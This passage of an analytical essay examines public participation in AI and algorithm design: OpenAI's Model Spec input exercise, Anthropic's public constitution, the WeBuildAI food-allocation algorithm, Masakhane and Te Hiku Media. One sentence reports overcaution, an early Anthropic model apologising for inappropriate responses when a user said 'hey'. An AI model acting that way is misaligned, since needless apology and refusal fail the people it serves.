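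About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. Others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Participants saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four AI-generated answers and explained their ranking. They also rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. They did not have to read the Model Spec.

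OpenAI then had an AI model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn those disagreements into proposals. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' apparent wish for the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent,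 but a person cannot read every response once the number of participants grows.

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned products and practical constraints. The table shows three of the outcomes.

| Proposal | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a general audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | The existing wording was ambiguous |
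| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of large-scale targeted persuasion |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Unresolved risks and practical difficulties |

The public had some influence, because OpenAI changed the text in response to participants' preferences. But the adopted change in the table clarified an existing rule. The two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt had considerable support and would have allowed the model to do more. OpenAI had also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. Participants did not get to review the final proposals, so OpenAI could not be sure it had interpreted their preferences correctly.

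### Why agreement was so high

The 80% agreement rate depends heavily on what OpenAI asked, so it is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it sounds. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses data from the same participants, lists twelve parts of the Model Spec that OpenAI used to generate the prompts. Participants therefore had little opportunity to raise subjects outside the document, even those they cared about most. For example, a teacher might think that a chatbot should never write a pupil's essay, but her rankings will not show this if none of her prompts involves homework.

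The four answers also limited what people could express. A participant who disliked all of them still had to put one first, and if the ranker put the same answer first, that counted towards agreement with the Model Spec.

Some of the agreement may come from the ranker rather than the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the document. Where the Model Spec is vague, the ranker may choose the answer that people tend to like. Running the ranker without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement falls could test this. It would also help to know the score for guessing, which would be 50% if the rate is based on choosing between pairs of answers.

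An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. Agreement of 80% could mean that everyone accepts most of the Model Spec, or that four-fifths of people accept all of it and the rest reject all of it. Hitzig and colleagues found signs of real disagreement. They turned participants' criteria into scores to predict which answers people would prefer. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs of answers, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

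They also checked what OpenAI's models wrote against popular criteria for each prompt, usually four, and the models generally met about two. This result is not directly comparable with the 80%, because it concerns the models' responses and not what the Model Spec required. But it shows that the same participants can appear more or less satisfied depending on the measure.

Anthropic's participants agreed for a different reason. Many of their statements, such as that AI should be respectful, were so general that few people would object. People tend to start disagreeing when they apply such a principle. Two people may both want a respectful chatbot, but one may think respect means correcting a user's false belief and the other that it means leaving the belief alone. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

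### Comparing the two exercises

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Matched US adults on four characteristics, but only among people who followed AI | Covered 19 countries, but only people who could read English, and a third lived in the US |
| Inclusion of people likely to be harmed | No special recruitment | Varied participants, but no special recruitment reported |
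| Equity of the model's behaviour | Slightly less stereotyping | Measured agreement with the Model Spec, not fairness between groups |
| Agenda control | Participants could propose rules for others to vote on, within limits set by the organisers | Participants answered OpenAI's prompts; nobody else rated the criteria they wrote |
| Influence on the product | One principle adopted, according to Peter and Devlin | Some changes to the Model Spec |

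Anthropic had to choose between representativeness and inclusion. It considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but decided that a representative sample was a reasonable first step. In a sample of 1,000 that mirrors the population, a group that makes up 2% of the country has about 20 members. That is fair if everyone has the same amount at stake, but if a chatbot is much more likely to insult or misinform that group, 20 votes may not be enough to get the problem noticed.

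The requirement to follow AI news made this worse. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but that standard is much easier to meet than having recently discussed and read about AI. The screen would exclude a cleaner who never reads about technology but whose next employer uses a chatbot to sort job applications. Huang and colleagues recommend more education about AI when working with communities that have had little exposure to it, and this education could replace some of the screening.

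Readers of the published analysis also cannot tell whether any group rejected the rules that passed. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that participants spoke for others like them. Both are good reasons, but as a result, a principle could have been unpopular with, say, older people without anyone noticing.

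Anthropic's participants had more control over the agenda. A new idea on Polis could win support from strangers and become a training rule. In OpenAI's exercise, only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so it could not gather support from others. The organisers still set limits in Anthropic's case. The moderators removed statements about what the product should do rather than the values it should follow, including a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. The participants did not make the decision to remove that proposal, though many people would welcome it.

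OpenAI's participants probably had more effect on a real product, even though Anthropic's had more control over the agenda. Neither company asked participants whether it should build the chatbot, who should have access to it or how to share the profits.

### Why companies do this work, and why they avoid it

Such exercises were rare before these two. To find out why, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023 for *Going public*. The researchers worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that does not take money from technology companies.

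The practitioners liked the idea of public participation. Some thought companies had a duty to involve people from different backgrounds. Others saw a commercial benefit, because a company that understands what people want can build a more useful and profitable product. Several said they had to present work on bias or fairness in terms of revenue to get colleagues' support.

But the practitioners could describe few projects of their own, and more often mentioned methods that they had heard about. The most common method was consultation, usually with experts and not with the general public. They gave several reasons for doing so little:

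- Participation takes time and money, and its benefits are hard to measure. One interviewee wanted to do more but thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority.
- No team was clearly responsible for it. People who took it on could find themselves working against the direction of the company, with little recognition.
- Staff worried about exploiting participants or engaging in participation-washing, and some felt unable to do the work well enough to justify it.
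- Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, which might reveal commercial secrets or attract criticism.
- General-purpose systems have so many uses that participants struggled to say anything specific about them.

A company can invite people's views and still control the result. One practitioner said that after a participatory project, the company told staff to "go back and get a different answer". The practitioner also described colleagues treating a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair.

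These interviews are good evidence about the obstacles but weaker on how common they are. Twelve people cannot represent the industry, and three of them did not allow the researchers to quote them. Most already had an interest in participation or ethics, which makes it more striking that they knew of so few projects, though some may have kept quiet about confidential work. In *Going public*, a longer version for policymakers, Groves (2023) adds that several technology companies were cutting their ethics teams around that time. Microsoft, for instance, laid off its whole ethics and society team in March 2023.

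Both exercises avoid some of these obstacles. An online vote or ranking task can reach 1,000 people without months of meetings, and both companies published their methods and data. OpenAI's specific prompts also gave people something concrete to judge, which the practitioners had found hard to do for general-purpose systems. But using set prompts gave OpenAI control over the agenda, because it had to choose which ones people would see.

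### Who decides now

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company now writes the Spec. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and dozens have written parts of it. Staff from research, safety, legal, communications and other teams give input before a broad group from these teams approves the final text. Members of the public can send feedback but have no vote.

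OpenAI lists public feedback as one of four regular sources of changes to the Model Spec, alongside problems that staff find, new company policies and new products. It says many changes since 2024 have come from feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. It does not say how many came from each, so it is hard to judge how much difference collective alignment has made. Changes may also take time to affect how ChatGPT behaves, because OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

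Publishing the document gives outsiders some power. A user who gets a strange answer can check whether OpenAI intended it, and a journalist can point out where a model breaks the company's rules. Anyone who can read the document can scrutinize the model this way, whether or not a company has recruited them. But the effect depends on whether OpenAI cares about the criticism.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It replaced the list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. This makes public influence harder to trace. In the 2023 experiment, a reader could follow a statement from the vote to a numbered principle and then to the model's training, but the new passages of reasoning have no such link to a vote. The 2023 experiment is therefore not evidence that the public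 shaped the new constitution. To show that, Anthropic would need to identify which passages it wrote or changed because of public input.

### The case for keeping the final decision

OpenAI's best argument for keeping the final decision is that people judging one answer at a time can't see some harms. A letter that persuades one undecided voter looks harmless, and a participant might reasonably rank it first. But a campaign could use the same ability to send a million letters, each aimed at its reader's fears. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Someone has to consider these wider effects before changing a rule for everyone.

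OpenAI's other arguments are practical. A rule may require the model to work out a user's intentions, which it cannot always do reliably. A change can also have consequences too complicated for any one person to foresee, so OpenAI wants many kinds of specialist to review it.

Anthropic's account of its experiment shows why developers need some discretion, though not why they should always have the last word. The first models the company trained put so much weight on avoiding harm that one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous inappropriate responses. The developers fixed this by giving less weight to harmlessness in training. Participants had not voted on that weight, and few would have known it existed.

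Another reason not to make such results binding is that they lack a democratic mandate. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public, and private exercises cannot replace democratic decisions, as Birhane and colleagues argue. However, the employees who currently make these decisions were not elected either.

These arguments justify letting OpenAI reject dangerous or unworkable changes, but not letting it choose all the questions or have only its own employees review the answers. OpenAI's reviewers have interests of their own, and one of the Model Spec's stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate". OpenAI could keep its veto and still let participants choose some of the prompts. It could also send its final proposals back to them, and show them the evidence about targeted persuasion before asking whether they still wanted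 tailored political content. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants discuss the issues with one another, which might produce more considered views than voting alone.

In June 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a much larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record, which asked nearly 52,000 Americans about AI in general (Anthropic, 2026). Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of respondents. Rules about how Claude answers questions can do little to prevent job losses, because employers decide whether to replace staff with AI and companies like Anthropic decide what to build and sell. Neither exercise gave participants a say in those decisions.

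## A food charity's allocation algorithm: participants who set the decision rule

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. The charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped build an algorithm for deciding who should get each donation of food, and their priorities became its decision rule. This gave them a more direct role than the people OpenAI and Anthropic asked how a chatbot should behave, because those companies then decided what to do with the answers.

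### The charity's problem

412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops, caterers and other donors. When a donor calls, a dispatcher at the charity chooses a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. At the time of the study, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly.

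Staff were unsure how to balance fairness against efficiency. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods can get less. Lee and colleagues defined efficiency as the distance a donation travels, and equity as giving donations to recipients with greater need. They let participants decide how much each should count.

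### From a person's choices to a model

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 on-screen questions. Every question described two made-up recipients, and the participant chose which one should get the donation. The descriptions covered eight factors: travel time, the number of clients, their access to fresh food, income and poverty in their neighbourhood, the weeks since the organisation's last donation, its total donations over three months, and the type of food.

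A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. The resulting model scores any recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a volunteer's model gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant pantry with poverty at 0.8 and travel time at 0.6 scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0. A nearby pantry with poverty at 0.3 and travel time at 0.1 scores 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the model ranks it below the distant one.

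People don't always answer consistently, so the model treats each choice as partly random. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the system's designers, sets this randomness so that the probability of choosing A over B is Φ(score of A − score of B), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the distant pantry scores 0.5 higher, the volunteer would choose it about 69% of the time.

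Participants could also write their own rules by assigning points to each factor and testing the totals on a few examples. Many then answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the program could update its estimate. Finally, fifteen participants compared the two models without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the model the program had learned from their answers, and five chose their own rules.

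The learned models were fairly accurate. Averaged across the 14 participants with published figures, they predicted 83% of answers to 50 new questions, compared with 78% for the written rules. The worst learned model predicted only 56% of a volunteer's answers, barely better than chance, while the same volunteer's written rules predicted 80%.

Some participants put other concerns ahead of accuracy. A shelter director chose his own rules even though they predicted his answers less well, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. One of the charity's staff found that she had favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules, but had given more weight to travel time when she chose between pairs of recipients, because she was then thinking about daily operations. She kept the model based on her choices between pairs because she considered it more realistic.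 The method of asking had affected which priorities she expressed, and therefore how her model would vote.

### How the models vote

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda count, a voting method that gives a recipient more points the higher it is ranked. With three recipients, first place gets two points, second place one and last place none.

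In this invented example, the Riverside pantry is closest to the donor, the Hilltop pantry is far away in the poorest area, and a family shelter is in between.

| Voter's model | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Riverside | Shelter | Hilltop |
| Pantry manager | Hilltop | Shelter | Riverside |
| Volunteer | Shelter | Riverside | Hilltop |

The shelter wins with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, against 3 for Riverside and 2 for Hilltop. Each recipient has one first place, but only the shelter is never ranked last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the method as favouring "breadth of acceptability" over depth of support. The same paper shows that a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences ranks answers in the order a Borda count would, though the people involved may not think of it as voting.

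The researchers chose the Borda count partly because the models make mistakes when predicting people's preferences. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* proves that the Borda count is likely to give the same result with predicted preferences as with true ones. The proof does not extend to a large family of voting methods based on head-to-head majorities. Even with the Borda count, prediction errors can swap two recipients whose scores are nearly equal.

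In the real system, some votes counted for more than others. All but one participant thought that a group's voting power should depend on its role, and the researchers averaged the shares that participants proposed:

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
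| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Participants gave staff the most say because staff ran the service and knew it best. They gave donors the least, and donors themselves agreed, because a donor's involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

These shares can change the result. If each of the three voters in the example is given their group's weight (46 for the dispatcher, 24 for the pantry manager and 19 for the volunteer), Riverside gets 2 × 46 + 0 × 24 + 1 × 19 = 111 points and the shelter gets 1 × 46 + 1 × 24 + 2 × 19 = 108. The food now goes to Riverside, the closest recipient and the one the dispatcher preferred, instead of the shelter, which was acceptable to everybody.

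### Who voted, and who ate the food

The final algorithm contained 23 models, one of which belonged to a married or cohabiting couple who took part together. The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers offered $10 an hour and accepted volunteers roughly in the order they replied, while checking for a range of experience. One participant was Asian and the rest were white. Of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and average household income was $65,700. Eight participants, including four of the six donors, dropped out before choosing between their two models, but the algorithm still counted the votes of the models built from their early answers.

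Nobody took part as a client of a pantry or shelter, so the people who relied on the food had no say in the algorithm. The recipient organisations' votes came from their employees, one of whom worked at an animal shelter. About one in five Pittsburgh residents is food insecure, according to Axios' *Pittsburgh food rescue scales up as hunger deepens* (2025).

Lee and colleagues give two main reasons for leaving clients out. The first is that clients generally didn't know how the food reached them, so they lacked the experience to judge the effects on everyone else. This is a weak reason, because the researchers explained every factor to the people who did take part, and clients know more than most volunteers about being short of food. The second is that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for clients. This was a real obstacle, although the researchers could have asked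 pantries to put up a notice. They had interviewed some clients for an earlier study, and they planned to include clients in the next version.

Other food charities have tried to involve clients. Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) lists making decisions about a programme as one way its clients can participate. Letting clients make decisions includes the people with the most at stake, which the Pittsburgh project did not do.

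Later writers have tended not to mention this gap. Birhane and colleagues cite the project as an example of participation helping to build algorithms that serve communities. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites it as evidence that participation can align an algorithm with "local values", though these were the values of two dozen people who gave, moved or handed out the food.

### Tests on past donations

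*WeBuildAI* (2019) ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
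| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations much more evenly and sent somewhat more of them to poorer areas, without longer journeys. Evenness is easy to achieve, since a program that picked recipients at random did better than the algorithm, with a Gini index of 32. But random choice would not have favoured poorer areas, so the algorithm's advantage was in combining several aims.

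Spreading food evenly among organisations can also spread it unevenly among people. One participant worked for an after-school programme with 20 clients a month and another for a pantry with 500. A carload of food is about 60 meals, which is three meals per client at the programme but one for every eight clients at the pantry.

The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or couldn't take the type of food, but it didn't account for recipients who refuse a delivery or don't answer the phone, or for volunteers who decline a long drive. Part of the dispatchers' apparent favouritism may have come from calling organisations that usually said yes.

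A bigger problem is that the comparison can't show whether participation caused the improvement, because the researchers compared their algorithm with busy dispatchers, not with an algorithm designed by experts alone. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) also found that their own matching algorithm, developed using 412 Food Rescue's data, was much fairer than current practice. After academics redesigned the matching system of Feeding America, a national network of food banks, more donations went to smaller food banks and less food was wasted, according to Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026). A system that keeps track of who has been missing out may be enough to make distribution fairer.

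Everyone interviewed said that the charity's openness to different groups increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity, and eight came to view the charity more sympathetically. But one volunteer's trust in the charity fell when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys, but learned that many gave recipients' needs just as much weight. The people interviewed had chosen to join the study and most had stayed with it, so their views may not reflect how others would react.

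### How much the participants controlled

Few AI projects let participants set a model's objective. Even here, they controlled only some of the decisions that shaped it:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to have an algorithm | The charity |
| Which groups could vote | The researchers |
| Which factors to consider | The researchers, from a list based on earlier interviews |
| How much each factor matters | Each participant |
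| How much voting power each group has | The participants, by averaging their answers |
| How to count the votes | The researchers |
| Who gets a particular donation | A dispatcher, from 12 suggestions |

The factors came from *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, in which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo studied what people connected with the charity thought was fair. The WeBuildAI researchers kept the factors that came up most often and for which reliable data existed. They left out how quickly an organisation could hand out food, although people had considered this important. They also hid each organisation's type and address, in case these prompted assumptions about clients' race, age or gender. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented participants from choosing to put family shelters first.

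The form of the models also limited which preferences participants could express. Kahng (2021), another of the system's designers, reports in the thesis *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* that several people preferred medium-sized organisations, because a carload was too much for a small one and too little for a large one. The learned models could not represent this preference, because they could only favour either larger organisations or smaller ones. The team tried more flexible models, but these performed worse because there was too little data.

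Participants had little say over the Borda count. The researchers explained it at a one-hour workshop with five people and in later interviews, and most reactions were positive. But three people found it hard to think of any alternative, and the shelter director said he was "okay with it" for that reason. This is closer to consultation than to agenda control, because participants were reacting to the only method offered.

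Participants had a great deal of influence over the algorithm's priorities but much less over the framework around them. Staff kept the most power, with nearly half the vote and the final choice of recipient. Participants supported both arrangements. They wanted a dispatcher to be able to use information missing from the algorithm, such as which organisation makes peach pies.

### The objection to adding up preferences

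Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Their argument covers WeBuildAI, but their main example is San Francisco's public schools. Families there ranked schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as possible. The school board voted in 2018 to redesign the system, partly because it had failed to make schools more diverse.

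They identify three mistaken assumptions behind such systems. The first is that people have fixed preferences to report, but parents spent a lot of time researching schools and relied on advice from friends, and well-off white parents tended to want the same few schools. The second is that preferences express everything people need. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted better programmes in poorly funded neighbourhoods, but a family could not ask for that by ranking existing schools. The third is that the sum of individual preferences reflects what is best for the group. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

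All three assumptions are doubtful in Pittsburgh too. The staff member whose priorities changed depending on how they were asked did not have one fixed set of preferences. A participant choosing between two pantries could not suggest buying a fridge for the smaller one so that it could accept more food. And if most voters prefer short journeys, adding up their votes will not help a remote neighbourhood, however good its case.

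Deliberation could help with these problems, because people who discuss a decision can give reasons, change their minds and propose new options. Robertson and Salehi still accept that combining preferences, as voting does, can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources. They also recommend letting people express views on a system's settings, as WeBuildAI did. The volunteers and donors in Pittsburgh were perhaps equal enough in power and resources for voting to build trust, but the missing clients were not.

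Lee and colleagues anticipated much of this critique before it appeared. They accept that numbers miss some of the nuance of real life, but argue that an algorithm can't work without them. Letting people set the numbers themselves reduces the risk that a designer will misinterpret what they want. The researchers also intended the process to encourage reflection. One volunteer noticed that he had favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, decided that size should not matter, and tested this rule on new cases. The researchers suggest that groups with polarised opinions might also need an open public forum.

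This addresses the worry that people give hasty or inconsistent answers, but private reflection cannot replace hearing other people's reasons. The volunteer who lost trust in the charity saw the staff's priorities only after everyone had built their models. She hoped the staff would reconsider, but she had not been at the workshop and had no meeting where she could persuade them.

Voting is practical for daily decisions, since a committee could not meet 100 times a day to discuss where to send bread. It may also reduce the internal exclusion that Young described, because speaking confidently doesn't give a participant's model more weight. It therefore makes sense to discuss the general rules and leave the daily decisions to a vote. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a similar system for allocating funds. A committee of citizens first discusses and defines the areas in which projects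 should have an effect, and these definitions become part of the formula that determines which projects get money.

### What the charity adopted

It is unclear whether 412 Food Rescue ever used the voting system for live donations. The researchers built it into the charity's software and said a field trial was their next step. Kahng calls the system "implemented" and says staff appreciated it, which could refer to everyday use or only to the research sessions. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia was still presenting results from 2018 data. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the voting method for governing AI systems built from many people's models, but the paper's own system was run centrally.

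The charity did adopt a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that grew out of 412 Food Rescue, introduced it in 2024. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (2024) explains that the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food, then moves others up the list if they are nearby or haven't received a donation recently. Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study, helped with the research behind the tool, but the description doesn't mention participants' models or votes.

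Ridge, one of the platform's directors, reports in *People Over Algorithms* that organisations that had been in the bottom quarter for deliveries have since doubled their deliveries. This is a promising result from real use, which WeBuildAI lacks. But the article gives no comparison group, and some of the increase might have happened anyway, because organisations tend to get busier after an unusually quiet period.

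The tool's two main ranking factors, distance and time since the last donation, are the ones the charity's staff weighted most heavily in 2019. Donors, volunteers and recipient organisations tended to consider poverty, income and access to food about as important as these two factors. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include local food insecurity but left it out because the data did not cover all the areas its partners serve. As a result, the tool is closer to the staff's priorities than to those of the other participants.

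## African and Māori language technology: who owns what a community makes

In Pittsburgh, volunteers and donors helped set an algorithm's priorities, but the charity kept control of the software. Speakers of African languages and of Māori have gone further and built language technology themselves, so they also had to decide who else could use it. Masakhane, an online community of researchers working on African languages, publishes its data and models for anyone to download. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps its recordings from outside companies and lets people use its tools only on certain conditions.

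### Masakhane: open roles and voted agendas

Translation software learns from large collections of matching sentences in two languages. Africa has 2,144 living languages, and most have very little text online. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, found that Luo, which has 4.2 million speakers, had no Wikipedia articles. African researchers were scarce too, with only five African affiliations among the 2,695 at the field's five main conferences in 2018.

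Nekoto and colleagues argue that a team without speakers of a language struggles to find texts, notice faulty translations in its data or judge a finished model. Masakhane, which began at an African machine learning event in 2019, wanted speakers to do all of these jobs. In its first year it worked like this:

1. Anyone could join, with no qualifications required.
2. Newcomers chose their own role and could change it. Someone who arrived wanting to translate teaching materials might end up training models.
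3. Tutorials showed them how to train a small translation model on Google's online computing service. More experienced researchers, some from outside Africa, acted as mentors and learned about the languages in return.
4. Members held weekly video meetings, voted on the agendas and published notes for anyone who had missed a meeting.
5. Contributors picked the languages they cared about and published their models, data and scores.

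Within a year Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, which are trained models with published scores that later researchers can try to beat. Most of the models translate from English, and together these cover 39 African languages. Of the 37 members who answered a survey, 86.5% said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, though people who had stopped participating were probably less likely to reply.

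Members chose the research questions as well as working on them, which gave them real control over the agenda. A Namibian participant ran sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about their clothing, songs and prayers, and a group of Nigerians translated their own stories and university theses into Yoruba and Igbo. But control over the agenda couldn't make up for the shortage of existing text, and most of the 46 models were trained on JW300, a collection of texts written for missionary purposes.

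Speakers on the team exposed this weakness. In ten days, 11 volunteers corrected 707 machine translations of TED talks and a COVID-19 survey. BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100, measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. The model for Dendi, a West African language, scored 22.3 on religious text and would have looked usable without the volunteers' work. On the COVID-19 survey it scored 0.27 against their corrected version, which means they had replaced almost all of its output. The Yoruba model scored 85.9 on the same survey.

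### Te Hiku Media: a broadcaster that five tribes own

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs collectively to five tribes. The New Zealand government had suppressed the Māori language for decades, and the station exists to help revive it. Its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, and accounts by its leaders and partners show how it came to build speech technology:

1. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met at a tribal meeting place and passed two resolutions that set the station on a digital path. They also confirmed its purpose, which included nurturing the Māori of their own region.
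2. Staff digitised thousands of hours of recordings but found that typing them out by hand was far too slow. In 2018 they won a grant to teach computers Māori.
3. They explained the plan to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. This worked, but they needed far more speech, including from children and second-language learners.
4. They launched a public campaign. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. That produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech, or about 80 phrases per person at five seconds each.
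5. Te Hiku built the first Māori speech recogniser from these recordings, used it to transcribe the archive, and kept the data out of the hands of outside companies.

The 2,500 readers had a much smaller role than Masakhane's members. Like ImageNet's crowd workers, they did a short task that somebody else had designed. The difference from ImageNet is that Te Hiku holds the result, and its trustees represent the five tribes, so a reader from one of those tribes has some way of holding them to account. But Birhane and colleagues write that the readers came from across New Zealand, and those from other tribes had no formal control.

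| | Masakhane | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone with internet access | Māori speakers and learners |
| Who set the agenda | Participants, by voting | Staff, with elders and the tribes' trustees |
| Who may use the results | Anyone | People whose purposes fit Māori customs |
| Who can turn a company away | Nobody, once the data is public | Te Hiku |

### Why wide participation did not settle who gains

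Masakhane did very well on participation. It also did fairly well on inclusion, although members needed a decent internet connection and spare time, and most of the 37 survey respondents were undergraduates. But participation and inclusion gave members no control over who would profit from their work. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use the community's data to improve their own products, give little back and become the accepted authorities on African languages. They don't cite a company that has done this.

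Tarkowski (2026) points out in *NOODL*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, that an open licence offers the same terms to a researcher in Nairobi as to a multinational. Suppose both download 100 hours of Luo speech. The researcher has to rent computing power by the hour and spends a year building a transcription app. The company adds the recordings to a model it is already training and launches a Luo feature in two months. When the researcher's app is ready, her likely customers already have the company's feature. The data was free to both, but only the company had the computers, engineers and customers to make money from it quickly.

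Luo speakers might still be better off. A patient who can read a hospital letter in her own language benefits regardless of who owns the software, and she may benefit years earlier than if everyone had waited for a local product. But open data could improve access to such services while the profits and jobs go elsewhere. People also need electricity and a device to use translation software, as Nekoto and colleagues note.

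### The case for openness

Masakhane chose openness for its members' benefit. *Masakhane* (2020), its founding paper, sets out the community's aims to build a network of African researchers and to share research that helps preserve languages and makes them more visible. The community also hopes other new research communities will copy its methods.

Sharing also saves work. Nekoto and colleagues found that African language data was hard to find because researchers had often published it in closed journals or never digitised it, so each new project risked starting from nothing. A student with no laboratory can download a Masakhane model, improve it and publish the result, which other people can rerun to find mistakes. A usable translation system also encourages people to write and translate more, which produces more text for the next system, a cycle that has benefited English and French for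 years.

Te Hiku refused to share its data, but it has benefited from openness too. *Indigenous ASR*, by two of its leaders (Mahelona and Jones, 2020), explains that they built the first recogniser with DeepSpeech, which is open-source software. A small broadcaster probably could not have written such a program from scratch, so the project depended on code that others had shared.

### The case for control

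Te Hiku acknowledges the value of open source in its licence, but objects that most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to take advantage of it, partly because colonisation held them back. It argues that opening everything would therefore mean being "colonised digitally". Companies with no connection to the language would be best placed to use Māori recordings, and their products would then influence how the next generation speaks it.

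Te Hiku also objects on principle. It describes itself as the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. The Māori word for this guardianship, kaitiakitanga, covers caring for something on behalf of both ancestors and descendants. Te Hiku treats each recording as part of a relationship with the speaker and the speaker's family line. On this view, it has no right to give the recordings away, even if a company promised an excellent free product in return.

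Many African researchers want something between these positions. Melissa Omino, a Kenyan legal scholar, says that the language communities she works with are not refusing to share but object that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, similarly objects that standard licences were not designed to protect cultural integrity.

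The disagreement is partly about facts. The case for openness is strong if local developers can use open data nearly as fast as multinationals can, but much weaker if multinationals always get there first. This probably varies by language, because a company has more reason to move quickly on Swahili, with some 98 million speakers, than on Dendi, with about 257,000. For speakers of a small language, neglect may be a greater risk than exploitation. But market facts would not settle the objection of principle, which is about who has the right to decide.

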